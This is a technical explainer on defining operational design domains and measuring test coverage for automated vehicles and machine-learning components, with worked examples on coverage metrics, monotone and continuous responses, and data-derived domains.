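# Demonstrating test coverage of an operational design domain for software and machine-learning components

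## What an operational design domain is and what covering it means

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. The term comes from driving automation. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, defined it in standard J3016 as the operating conditions under which an automated driving system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". The British standards body BSI repeats that wording in its glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) and adds that the limits may concern weather, geography, time of day, traffic or the road. Engineers also define ODDs for trains, and the idea applies to any system that has to be verified before use.

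Testers cannot try every situation a domain allows, since rainfall alone can take endless values. They therefore report coverage, the share of a stated set of items that their verification has exercised. The items may be conditions in the domain, pieces of the program, or defects that the tests should catch, so 95% coverage means something different in each case.

Regulators have begun to ask for this kind of evidence. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, which a UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected to enter into force in January 2027. Manufacturers will have to support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and road tests across the ODD, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. The draft summarised in the law firm Sidley's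 *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) set no quantitative performance requirements, so each manufacturer has to argue how much testing is enough.

### A small domain

An ODD can be very short. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. For longer ODDs, ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), provides a scheme with three top-level classes: scenery (whatever stays in place, such as roads and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, light, data connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself).

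The table shows a domain for an imaginary driverless bus. Its rain and speed limits come from examples in the standard. The last column divides each parameter into bins, the intervals or categories that testers use for counting.

| Parameter | Class | Permitted range | Bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Scenery | Two road types in one town | Minor, distributor |
| Rainfall | Environment | Under 2.5 mm per hour | Dry, light rain |
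| Light | Environment | Daylight, or night with street lamps | Day, night |
| Nearest road user | Dynamic | Three kinds | Pedestrian, cyclist, car |
| Speed | Dynamic | Up to 70 km/h when dry, 40 km/h in rain | 0–20, 20–40, 40–70 km/h |

Multiplying the number of bins for each attribute gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations. Twelve of them have the bus going faster than 40 km/h in rain, which the domain forbids, so 60 remain. A tester who calculates coverage out of 72 will wrongly count the forbidden combinations as gaps in testing.

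Loose wording makes an ODD broader. Under ISO's rules, a developer who lists a broad attribute such as rainfall includes every subdivision of it, even cloudbursts. Naming a zone includes everything inside it except what the developer expressly excludes. If a bus can handle only light rain, its ODD must state the 2.5 mm limit.

One vehicle may also have several ODDs, because the vocabulary that ISO and SAE share ties each ODD to a feature (reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems for on-road motor vehicles*). For example, motorway driving can have one ODD and automatic parking another.

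An ODD describes the conditions a product is designed for. ISO uses a separate term, the target operational domain, for the conditions at the place of deployment, which often go beyond the ODD. A bus whose ODD excludes heavy rain may be deployed in a town that gets it, so the bus needs some way to detect heavy rain and either stop safely or hand over control. For this reason, ISO recommends tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it.

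### Written rules and trained networks

A hand-written program follows rules that people wrote. If the bus brakes for obstacles closer than 20 m, a programmer put that number in the code, and the specification may explain why. When a test fails, the programmer can look for the line responsible and change it.

Developers build a neural network differently. They arrange simple arithmetic units, called neurons, whose connections carry adjustable numbers, often millions of them. They then supply examples labelled with the right answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers so that the network gets as many examples right as possible. No line of code in the resulting network defines a pedestrian. Engineers call a part of a system built this way a learned component.

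Wiesbrock (2026) concludes in the technical report *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that ordinary bug fixing is impossible for neural networks in systems such as obstacle detection for trains, because nobody can tell where in the network a wrong answer arose. This is somewhat overstated, since developers can add the image that caused the error to the training data and retrain the network. But retraining can change parameters throughout the network, so earlier test results may not hold for the retrained version.

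### One test, from the domain to the verdict

RoboticLab's course text *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* divides testing into three steps: generating a test from the ODD, executing it, and judging the result.

To generate a test for the bus, a tester picks a combination of bins, such as a minor road in light rain at night with a cyclist ahead and a speed under 20 km/h. The tester then draws actual values, perhaps 1.2 mm of rain per hour and 15 km/h. Wiesbrock builds railway tracks the same way, choosing classes such as "very short" and "very curved" for each piece of track and then drawing real lengths and radii from the intervals those classes stand for. The method assumes that any two tests from the same class are equally good at exposing a given error, in which case one test per class is enough. Wiesbrock calls this assumption the uniformity hypothesis of partition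 testing.

Tests can run on a track with a real bus or in a simulator. Track tests are accurate, but RoboticLab describes them as slow, expensive, hard to control and sometimes dangerous. A simulator avoids these problems but introduces errors from its own model.

A test oracle is the rule that decides whether a test result is correct. RoboticLab describes two kinds. A golden model is an independently verified reference, and testers compare its output with the product's. This method is common in processor design. An anti-model is a set of states that the product must never enter, such as a collision, and any behaviour outside those states counts as correct. Anti-models suit driving because no reference driver gives the one right steering angle at every moment. They are also coarse, because they don't check whether the vehicle does its job, and a bus that stayed in the depot would pass.

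The oracle is harder to write for a learned component, because the requirement concerns the road while the network works on pixels. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) starts from the requirement that a detector identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the vehicle is 50 m away. It turns this into a rule about bounding boxes, the rectangles the network draws around what it detects. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. To apply the rule, someone must first mark the true box in every test picture. A network that draws no box around a pedestrian does not violate the rule, so missed pedestrians need a separate one. A coverage score will not reveal this kind of gap in the oracle, because a test counts as having exercised its item even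 when the oracle accepts a wrong answer.

### Coverage depends on its denominator

Written out, coverage is the number of items that the tests exercised divided by the number of items on the list. RoboticLab defines it as the completeness of validation over the ODD, which leaves open how to cut the ODD into items. Counted one at a time, the bins in the bus's domain number twelve, and three tests reach them all:

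- a pedestrian by day on a dry minor road, at 50 km/h
- a cyclist at night on a distributor road in light rain, at 15 km/h
- a car by day on a dry minor road, at 30 km/h

That is 100%. Counted by permitted combination, the same three tests reach 3 of 60, or 5%.

Testers also measure coverage against lists that don't describe the domain. Structural coverage counts elements inside the program, such as statements or branches, and aviation authorities expect it for flight software. In a neural network the elements are neurons, and Wiesbrock describes neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate, as a variant of statement coverage. Another denominator is a fault list, which lists the faults that a test set must detect. A fault is a defect in the system that may cause a failure, which is wrong behaviour.

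A toy example shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose one routine in the bus decides whether to brake for an obstacle. The specification requires braking when the obstacle is closer than 20 m on a dry road or 40 m in rain. The code decides whether it is raining, which sets the threshold, and whether the distance is below that threshold. Each of these two decisions has two outcomes, so the code has four branches.

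For the conditions, the tester combines dry and rain with distances of 0–20, 20–40 and 40–60 m, and counts exactly 20 m in the middle bin. That makes six. The fault list has four entries:

- the programmer typed 20 for the rain threshold
- the programmer typed 40 for the dry threshold
- the comparison runs the wrong way round
- the code brakes at the threshold itself as well as below it

| Test set | Branches | Conditions | Listed faults |
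|---|---|---|---|
| Two easy tests: dry at 50 m, rain at 10 m | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Six mid-bin tests: 10, 30 and 50 m, both dry and in rain | 4 of 4 (100%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Two aimed tests: dry at exactly 20 m, rain at 30 m | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

The easy tests run every branch but miss both wrong thresholds, because 50 m is far enough and 10 m is too close under either the correct or the wrong values. The mid-bin tests miss the fault at the threshold. On a dry road, only a test at exactly 20 m exposes that fault. A test at 30 m is in the same bin but misses it, so the uniformity hypothesis fails here. The aimed tests do well on the fault list because whoever chose them had read the list, but they leave four of the six conditions untried.

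Covering every condition does not guarantee covering every branch either. If the programmer adds a decision for when the rain sensor sends no reading, the routine has six branches, but the mid-bin tests take only five because a missing reading is not among the conditions.

All three scores can be 100% even when the software has a serious defect. Suppose the specification also required the 40 m threshold at night, and the programmer forgot to implement it. Seven daytime tests, the six mid-bin ones plus the one at exactly 20 m, would still bring every score to 100%, but the bus would brake late on every dry night. This defect lowers none of the scores because light is not among the six conditions, the code has no branch for it, and nobody put the omission on the fault list.

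### Random and systematic failures

A fault can sit in a product for years without doing harm. The mistyped rain threshold causes a failure only when it rains and an obstacle is between 20 and 40 m away. Such failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and recur under the same conditions in every bus that runs the same code. Random failures, such as a broken radar sensor, come from wear or chance damage. A spare radar helps when a sensor breaks, but a spare computer running the same routine will repeat the threshold mistake.

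Failures in trained networks are more systematic than the usual talk of error rates suggests. Once its weights are fixed, an image classifier ordinarily gives the same answer to the same image every time. The randomness comes from how testers sample the images. Wiesbrock argues that only statistical tests will do because networks are designed to draw statistical conclusions. A simpler reason to use statistics is that nobody can list in advance the images a network will get wrong.

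### Complete and representative test data

Test data are complete when they include every required condition or combination of conditions, which means 100% coverage of that list. They are representative when conditions occur in the proportions expected in use. Wiesbrock illustrates the difference with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy in use there would be 90.7%. Both testers had complete data because they included both animals, but neither measured the accuracy in use because their proportions were not representative.

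Wiesbrock presents representativeness as a new demand that comes with machine learning. The arithmetic would be the same for a hand-written classifier with those two error rates, but people use the result differently. Testers of ordinary code mostly look for faults that a programmer will repair, while a customer who buys a network accepts that some errors will remain and needs to know how many.

Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. If a condition occurs once in 10,000 trips, a random sample of 1,000 trips will miss it about nine times in ten. A complete test set has to include the condition, and will greatly overrepresent it unless the set is very large. Testers can correct for this by weighting each result by how often its condition occurs, as Wiesbrock suggests for the cats and dogs, if they know the frequencies.

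### What takes the place of physical limits

Engineers can use physics to infer much of how a brake will behave in conditions they haven't tested. For example, a car that stops in time from 60 km/h will also stop in time from 50 km/h on the same road. No comparable law connects a braking program's code for dry roads with its code for rain, or a neural network's output on one photograph with its output on another. Anyone who claims to have covered the domain of a program or a network therefore needs some other reason to believe that the untested conditions are safe too.

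## The argument that physics makes testing tractable

In *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Rahul Razdan of Tallinn University of Technology and three co-authors call the behaviour of a brake or an airframe physics-based execution and the behaviour of software decision-based execution. Physics-based execution is usually continuous, meaning that small changes in the conditions cause small changes in the result. In many respects it is also monotone, meaning that the result only gets better or only gets worse as a parameter increases. No physical law forces a program to be continuous or monotone, so RoboticLab concludes that testers must explore the program's whole domain.

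This argument is from first principles and isn't backed by an experiment. In their replies to the journal's reviewers, Razdan and colleagues called their history of testing methods a high-level outline and "not new". They also hold that lists of possible faults don't suit software. Still, it is easy to calculate how much physics reduces the testing needed, and when it doesn't reduce it at all.

### Scenarios that cannot happen

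Physical law rules out some scenarios before testing starts. Razdan and colleagues give the example of objects that defy gravity, which testers don't have to include.

A limit on speed removes far more. Suppose the driverless bus records a pedestrian's position ten times a second, in a 100 m by 100 m square divided into 1 m cells. The square has 10,000 cells, so ten positions in a row could form 10⁴⁰ sequences. But a pedestrian who runs no faster than 10 m/s moves at most 1 m between readings, so each new position must be in the same cell as the last one or in one of the eight around it. That leaves 10,000 × 9⁹ sequences, or about 4 trillion.

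Four trillion is still far too many to test. The limit also applies only to pedestrians, not to the data about them. A detector may lose a pedestrian in one reading and place her 30 m away in the next, and the program has to handle both.

### Finding a critical speed in seven tests

Monotone responses reduce the testing needed much more. Razdan and colleagues use the example of braking, where a car hits the obstacle above some critical speed and stops in time at every speed below it. This is because a car that brakes from 60 km/h passes through 50 km/h, and from then on it brakes like a car that started at 50 but with less road left. The reasoning assumes that braking depends only on the current speed, and not on how hot the brakes are, for example.

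Suppose a tester wants to find the critical speed to the nearest 1 km/h, somewhere between 1 and 100 km/h. If the response is monotone, each test can halve the remaining range. For example, if the car stops in time from 85 km/h but not from 86, the tester can find the boundary in seven tests by trying 50 (stops), 75 (stops), 88 (hits), 81 (stops), 84 (stops), 86 (hits) and 85 (stops). Seven tests are always enough, because the boundary has 101 possible positions and seven yes-or-no results can distinguish 2⁷ = 128.

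If the response to speed can take any form, a result at 50 km/h implies nothing about 49 km/h, and the tester needs 100 tests. Even those tests rely on the uniformity hypothesis, which here means assuming that 49.3 km/h gives the same result as 49 km/h. If the response is monotone, one test at the top speed of a bin is enough for the whole bin.

A second parameter with 100 bins, such as how slippery the road is, raises the number of tests to 10,000 if the response is arbitrary. If the response is monotone in both parameters, the tester can start with the highest speed on the driest road. When the car fails to stop, it would also fail at that speed on every more slippery road, so the tester tries the next lower speed. When the car does stop, all lower speeds on that road are safe too, so the tester moves to the next driest road. Each test eliminates one speed or one road, so the search takes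 at most 199 tests. For a third parameter, such as the weight of the passengers, the tester can repeat the search at each of 100 weights.

| Parameters with 100 bins each | Tests if the response is arbitrary | Tests to find the boundary if it is monotone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7 |
| 2 | 10,000 | At most 199 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | At most 19,900 |

The figures in the last column still grow about a hundredfold with each added parameter. With ten parameters, finding the whole boundary can take more than 10¹⁷ tests.

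Engineers test the worst case because confirming that a stated domain is safe takes far fewer tests than finding the boundary of safe operation. If the bus's braking only gets worse as speed or rain increases, one test at 70 km/h on a dry road and another at 40 km/h in rain of 2.5 mm per hour cover every combination of speed and rain that its domain permits.

Bisection assumes that the response is monotone and can't detect when that assumption is wrong. Suppose a programming mistake switches the brakes off at exactly 64 km/h. None of the seven tests above was run at 64 km/h, and their results fit a critical speed of 85 km/h perfectly. The tester needs some other reason to believe that the response is monotone, and for a brake, mechanics provides one.

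### Continuity and safety margins

Continuity reduces the number of tests needed when engineers know how fast the result can change with the input. They usually express this limit as a Lipschitz constant K, which means that changing the input by some amount changes the output by at most K times that amount. If a test passes with a margin m, every input within a distance m/K of the tested input also passes.

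Suppose the bus brakes at 5 m/s² for an obstacle 40 m away, and ignore any delay before the brakes act. Up to 70 km/h, its stopping distance grows by at most 1.1 m for each extra km/h. From 30 km/h the bus stops in 7 m, with 33 m to spare. The speed would have to change by at least 30 km/h to use up that margin, so this one test covers 0 to 60 km/h. From 60 km/h the bus stops in 28 m, with 12 m to spare. That margin allows a change of 11 km/h, so the second test covers 49 to 70 km/h. Together the two tests cover 0 to 70 km/h without assuming that the response is monotone.

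The tester has to measure the stopping distance for this to work, because a "pass" alone doesn't show how large the margin was. Results near the critical speed also cover very little, since the margin there is close to zero. The number of tests still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If each of six parameters needs ten values, covering every combination takes a million tests.

Continuity is no use without a value for K. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues (2011), in *Proving Programs Robust*, call a program robust if a single K holds for all values of its input, although K may depend on the input's size. They note that eˣ is continuous but not robust. Its slope is about 2.7 at x = 1 and about 22,000 at x = 10.

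Engineers can use the same idea for systems that change over time. *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions* (2013) describes a method for systems that switch between modes. The engineer supplies a "discrepancy function", which bounds how far apart two runs can drift if they start close together. One simulated run then covers a set of starting points around its own.

### Jumps in programs

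A single conditional statement can break continuity. On a dry road, the bus's routine does not respond to an obstacle 20 m away but brakes fully at 19.99 m, so no value of K is large enough. The designers intended that jump, but a faulty program can contain unintended ones. One conditional statement is enough to cause the mistake at 64 km/h, and tests at 63 and 65 km/h would both pass.

Conditional statements don't always make a program's output jump. In *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) dispute the common belief that physical systems are continuous and software is not. They show that many everyday programs are continuous, and that some are also Lipschitz continuous.

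For example, a routine that returns the larger of two numbers returns a if a is greater than b, and b otherwise. It switches branches where a and b are equal, so both branches give the same result there and the output doesn't jump. The bus's braking routine could also avoid jumps. If it raised the braking force evenly from zero at 25 m to full force at 20 m, the force would change by at most 20% of its maximum per metre.

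Chaudhuri and colleagues also provide a mostly automatic method for verifying that a program is continuous. The method analyzes the code itself, so a mistake like the one at 64 km/h would make the proof fail. This answers the strong claim that software has no continuity to exploit. But someone still has to carry out the proof for each program, and it will fail for a program whose output is supposed to jump.

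### Networks that are continuous but too steep

Most neural networks are continuous because they multiply, add and apply simple functions that have no jumps. The last step, choosing the label with the highest score, does jump, but the scores change without jumps. However, K can be enormous.

Adversarial examples are the clearest evidence of this. They are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer.

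A toy network with one neuron shows how such a small change can have a large effect. Its input is a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, which consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 1/255. The neuron multiplies each number by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it reports a pedestrian.

Suppose a picture of a pedestrian scores 3. An attacker changes every number by one step, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00004, but together they lower it by 5.9, and the network no longer detects a pedestrian. Changes in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.015.

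The Lipschitz calculation is useless here. If every number in the picture can change by up to x, the score can change by up to 1,505x. A margin of 3 therefore covers changes of up to 0.002, which is half a brightness step. No other picture is that close, so the test covers only the picture the tester used.

Testers who add random noise to their pictures will probably miss this weakness, and for the same reason random noise will rarely cause errors in the toy network during operation. But fog and low sun change many pixels together, and those changes may not cancel out. Real networks have many layers, each of which may magnify a change further, although for some networks a proof can establish a tighter limit.

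### A car that is safer when it goes faster

In *Product Assurance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Razdan (2025) describes how electronics and AI are disrupting established safety architectures in cars and aircraft. An automated car obeys the laws of physics, but software controls when it brakes. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) examines whether such a car is always safer when it is slower or farther from an obstacle.

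They found exceptions to both rules. In one example, the car has a 50% chance of detecting the obstacle each second. It brakes at 10 m/s² if the obstacle is within 11 m and at 3 m/s² if it is farther away. Starting 20 m away, the car has a 50% chance of avoiding a crash if its initial speed is 9 m/s, but only a 34% chance if it is 8 m/s. After one second, the faster car is 11 m from the obstacle and can brake hard. The slower car is still 12 m away, so it can only brake gently for another second, and by then it is often too late.

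Their other example has only one braking force, but the detector works better at close range. At 11 m/s, a car has a 31.5% chance of avoiding the obstacle if it starts 13 m away and a 29.6% chance if it starts 14 m away. Cleaveland and colleagues chose the numbers in both examples to produce the effect, and the cars react only once a second, so the examples don't show how often the rules fail.

Cleaveland and colleagues used a small model of an emergency braking system to test whether states assumed to be safer actually are. The model groups distances and speeds into intervals, so it doesn't determine exactly where the car will be next. They compared 17 pairs of states under all 11,664 ways of resolving that uncertainty. In 15 pairs, the state assumed to be safer was at least as safe every time. In the other two, this held in only 50% and 66% of cases, most likely because those states were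 close to a point where the controller changes its braking.

Assuming that the rules always hold made the calculations about ten times faster. It also understated the small model's worst-case crash probability, giving 1.0% instead of 1.4%. In a larger model, the same assumption gave estimates that were more pessimistic than the results of 300 simulated runs, 20 of which ended in a crash. A tester could reasonably make this assumption for most of the domain and separately test both sides of every threshold in the controller.

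### Resonance, buckling and chaos

Purely physical systems can break the rules too. An unbalanced wheel may shake a car at 100 km/h but run smoothly at 80 and 120. This is resonance, which happens when something pushes an object at or near the frequency at which it naturally vibrates. For a weight on a spring with little friction (2% of the damping that would just stop it swinging), a push at the natural frequency produces a movement 25 times as large as a steady push of the same force. At half that frequency the factor is 1.3, and at double it is 0.3. A tester who tried only those two frequencies would miss the danger. But engineers can calculate the natural frequency from the weight and the spring's stiffness, so they know which frequencies to test.

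A slender column buckles when the load on it gets too large. It shortens only slightly as the load grows and then suddenly bows sideways, so measurements at 90% of the critical load give little warning. Continuity doesn't help much, but bisection can still find the critical load because a column that holds one load also holds any smaller one.

In a chaotic system, such as one pendulum hanging from another, tiny differences grow quickly. If the gap between two runs doubles every second, a difference of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to a metre in 20 seconds. The motion is continuous, but K is about a million, so a test covers almost nothing beyond its starting point, which is also the problem with the toy network.

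Other systems are safest somewhere in the middle. Cleaveland and colleagues modelled a water tank that must neither run dry nor overflow. With 100 bins, a tester who knows one safe level near the middle can bisect on each side of it in about 12 tests. But the safest level may not be where people expect. In one of their examples, the tank holds 100 units, a faulty gauge reads either empty or full at random, and each refill adds 40 units. Over four steps, a tank that starts with 10 units has a 69% chance of staying safe, while one that starts with 40 has only a 48% chance, because two refills make it overflow.

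### Limits that engineers build into software

Programmers can limit the inputs a program has to handle. A variable that stores speed in one byte can take only 256 values, and two such variables have 65,536 combinations. Software tests also take little computation because, as Razdan and colleagues note, they don't require simulating physics. At a million tests per second, a computer can try every combination of two one-byte variables in less than a tenth of a second. Four variables take 72 minutes, but eight take about 585,000 years. Exhaustive testing is therefore practical for small routines but not for most complete programs.

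Checks on the input can restore some of the limits that physics sets. The bus's software can reject a reading in which a pedestrian moves 30 m in a tenth of a second. Razdan and colleagues propose a similar use of invariants, which are facts that always hold. One example is that real objects don't vanish.

Permissions limit what a program can do. If a bus's entertainment system has no permission to send commands to the brakes, it can't apply them, whatever its code contains. Testers therefore don't need to test the brakes with every film the system might play. But they must verify that the operating system enforces the permission, and Razdan and colleagues warn that the operating system has to meet a very high standard.

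For learned components, Razdan and colleagues suggest a guardian, a separate and more formally specified program that keeps the network's decisions within set bounds. Safety testing can then concentrate on the guardian, which should be simpler. They take the idea from computer processors, which run predicted instructions early to save time and undo the work if the prediction was wrong. A vehicle can't undo a collision, however, so its guardian has to detect a bad decision in time. The guardian may also depend on the same sensors as the network.

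Processors also show how far such limits can go. Designers keep a chip's components apart and connect them only through defined wiring. Engineers can then verify each component by itself and use simpler mathematics for the assembly, instead of solving the equations for the whole chip's electric and magnetic fields. Razdan and colleagues credit this approach with making it possible to validate systems with trillions of transistors. The constraints make chips slower and more expensive, and increase their power use. Car makers who train one large network to do everything from sensing to steering are moving away from such constraints.

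### A difference of degree

Razdan and colleagues describe products that combine physical and software execution in different proportions. In a car with electronic pedals, software replaces a mechanical link, but physics still determines most of the behaviour. In a self-driving car, software dominates. Physical systems can also behave steeply or erratically, and some programs are smooth or tightly bounded, so the two differ in degree.

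The practical gap between physical systems and software is still large, because engineers know the limits of a physical system from general laws. The mechanics of braking was known long before anyone designed the bus, and it applies to every vehicle. A program has a limit only if somebody built it in. A tester has to verify that the limit works before relying on seven tests in place of 100, and has to check it again after each software update, because an update can remove it.

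## How the domain is specified when physics does not bound it

Programmers write many of the limits on a program's input as preconditions, which are statements that must be true when a routine starts. A postcondition is a statement that must be true when the routine finishes. Together they form a contract in which the caller must satisfy the precondition and the routine must then satisfy the postcondition. If the precondition is false, the contract requires nothing of the routine.

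Suppose an online shop gives refunds to customers who fill in a web form. Its refund routine has three preconditions:

- the order exists in the shop's records
- the shop delivered it no more than 30 days ago
- the amount is at least one cent and no more than the customer paid, minus any earlier refunds

A computer can check each of these exactly, so testers can count the inputs inside the domain. An order that cost €500 allows 50,000 amounts and 31 ages in days, or 1.55 million combinations. At a million tests per second, a computer can try them all in under two seconds.

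Preconditions can still omit part of the domain, such as the timing of requests. If a customer clicks twice, two requests for the full €500 may arrive at the same moment. Each can read the record before the other changes it, so both satisfy the preconditions and the shop pays €1,000.

The way a range check is written also matters. Computers store the result of an impossible calculation, such as zero divided by zero, as a special value called "not a number", and every less-than or greater-than comparison with that value is false. If the driverless bus's software rejects distances below 0 m or above 200 m, this value gets through. The braking routine then checks whether the distance is less than 20 m, which is also false, so the bus doesn't brake. A check that accepts only distances from 0 to 200 m would reject the value. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*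 (Khlaaf, 2023) lists a similar hazard, in which the speed limit in a driverless car's planning software is set to "not a number" and the car accelerates out of control.

### How often each request occurs

A contract defines which inputs a program must handle but not how often each occurs. In the early 1990s John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, proposed that testers also write an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. Musa built the profile from the top down. He divided the probability among types of customer, then divided each type's share among types of user, and so on through system modes, functions and single operations.

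Suppose customers make 96% of the requests to the shop's program and employees make the rest. If 5% of customers' requests are for refunds, and 10% of those are for part of the price, customers' requests for partial refunds make up 0.48% of all requests. A representative set of 1,000 tests would include about five. The shop may want many more, because a mistake in a refund costs money and a mistake on the order-tracking page usually doesn't.

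### A flight envelope for a trained model

Aircraft engineers have long specified domains in physical quantities such as altitude and speed. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes how this specification changes when a system includes a trained model. It starts with the domain of the whole aircraft and allocates part of it to each layer below, down to the model. It sorts the parameters into three groups: environmental (such as air temperature), operational (such as altitude) and system health (such as whether the system must still work when a sensor has failed).

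One example is a model that assists with takeoff. It receives the altitude and the Mach number (the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound). The component that contains the model has to work from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 ft below sea level to 15,000 ft above it. The engineers have too little data from airfields below sea level, so they restrict the model to 0 ft and above. Other software in the component has to prevent inputs with lower altitudes from reaching the model. A test at Mach 0.1 and 0 ft is therefore at the edge of the model's domain but well inside the component's, so testers have to count coverage for each separately.

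Kaakai and colleagues divide the data that a model may meet into six categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data inside the domain | Mach 0.2 at 5,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Data that fall inside the domain only because of an error | The same reading, wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
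| Novelty | Data that would be outside if the list of parameters were complete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in warmer air than the training data came from |

Some corner cases can't occur. For example, an aircraft at Mach 0 and 15,000 ft would have to be on a runway at that altitude, and Kaakai and colleagues assume there is none.

Inliers and novelties are the hardest to catch because they look like nominal data, and a coverage score counts tests with them as ordinary successes. An independent second sensor can expose a scaling error. The novelty in the table comes from leaving out air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft moving at 100 m/s flies at Mach 0.31 in air at −15 °C but Mach 0.28 at 40 °C. A model that receives only altitude and Mach number cannot correct for this. Kaakai and colleagues note that monitoring may not detect novelties either, because engineers who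 knew what to monitor would have put it on the list.

A domain can also be too small. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so those readings are outliers if the domain limits takeoff speed to Mach 0.4, even when the product is meant for cargo aircraft. Engineers should therefore analyse the outliers they find in service and widen the domain where necessary.

### Deriving the domain from recordings

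Experts can usually give a sensible range for each parameter, but they may not know which combinations occur. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded conditions instead. The method has five steps:

1. Collect records of conditions that belong to the domain. Set some aside for step 5 and delete duplicates from the rest.
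2. Centre a bell-shaped function on each remaining record. Its value is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. Make the bells wide where records are close together and narrow where they are isolated.
3. To score a new condition x, combine the values αᵢ(x) of all the bells as α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)). For example, two bells with values of 0.5 and 0.6 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.
4. If a condition known to be outside the domain scores too high, narrow the bell that contributes most to its score. Repeat until no such condition scores too high.
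5. Choose a threshold that only a small share of the records set aside, such as 10%, fails to reach. Every condition that reaches it belongs to the domain.

A simpler approach is to draw the smallest region without holes or dents that contains every record, but that region also includes any gap in the middle of the data. Christensen and colleagues removed one region from data on aircraft collision avoidance and tested points from the gap. The simpler approach wrongly accepted 55% of them, compared with 4% for the bells before step 4 and 0.6% after it.

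The method is conservative where data are scarce. For a system that avoids collisions by climbing or descending, Christensen and colleagues applied the method to 622,110 recorded states and compared the result with the known domain. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the domain, but it accepted only 59% of the test conditions that were inside. For a system that avoids collisions by turning, it accepted only 46%. The 10% in step 5 does not apply to these tests because it covers only new conditions that resemble the records. Half of the test conditions were spread evenly over the whole range of the parameters, much of which the recorded states did not cover.

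Christensen and colleagues warn that the derived domain shows where data are dense, not where the system is safe. A dangerous condition stays in the domain if it occurs in the records. A tester who derives the domain from a set of recordings and then tests with the same recordings will also get a coverage score close to 100%, whatever conditions the recordings lack.

The number of parameters also matters. In a test with sparse data and five parameters, the volume shared by the derived and true domains was at most 3% of their combined volume at a fixed threshold. Narrower bell curves raised this to as much as 59%. A camera image contains far too many numbers for this method, so someone first has to choose a few parameters that describe it.

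### What a network receives at dusk

People usually specify such a domain with words such as "rain" or "dusk". But a small change in the network's input can change the description a lot. In the toy network's picture of 150,528 numbers, painting out a distant pedestrian who fills 10 × 20 pixels changes at most 600 numbers, or 0.4%. Brightening the whole picture by one step changes nearly all of them, but nobody would put the picture in a different bin.

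Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that testers who rely too much on the human description of the domain will miss safety problems and become falsely confident. They show a photograph in which an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. A domain defined by road types and weather has no bin for street art. Testers could add one, but Ryan and McDermid expect that adding conditions will close only a few more gaps.

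Ryan and McDermid propose that developers use the human description to design and train the network, then probe the trained network to find out which conditions it actually handles. Safety engineers would translate the gaps back into road conditions and look for a remedy elsewhere in the system. For the bus, that might be a radar that doesn't depend on the camera. Developers would retrain the network only if a gap is dangerous and no better remedy exists, because retraining can create new gaps. Ryan and McDermid also warn against assuming that the conditions people find difficult, such as fog, are the same ones in which a network performs poorly.

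They are unsure whether this probing is feasible and give no method for it. Their argument is a good reason to distrust bins that people chose for their own convenience. But a town can't decide where to run a bus from a set of pixel values, so it still needs a description in words. Kaakai and colleagues list brightness, contrast and blur as environmental parameters for optical sensors. These are a partial compromise because software can calculate them from the picture, although two pictures with the same values may show completely different scenes.

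### A probability for every combination

Wiesbrock keeps the human description and adds the probability of each combination of its classes, which gives an operational profile for a trained network. People can look up how often it snows or is cold, but rarely how often every combination of 20 such properties occurs. The modeller therefore supplies only the frequency of each property on its own and rules for how the properties depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination so that the individual frequencies stay the same.

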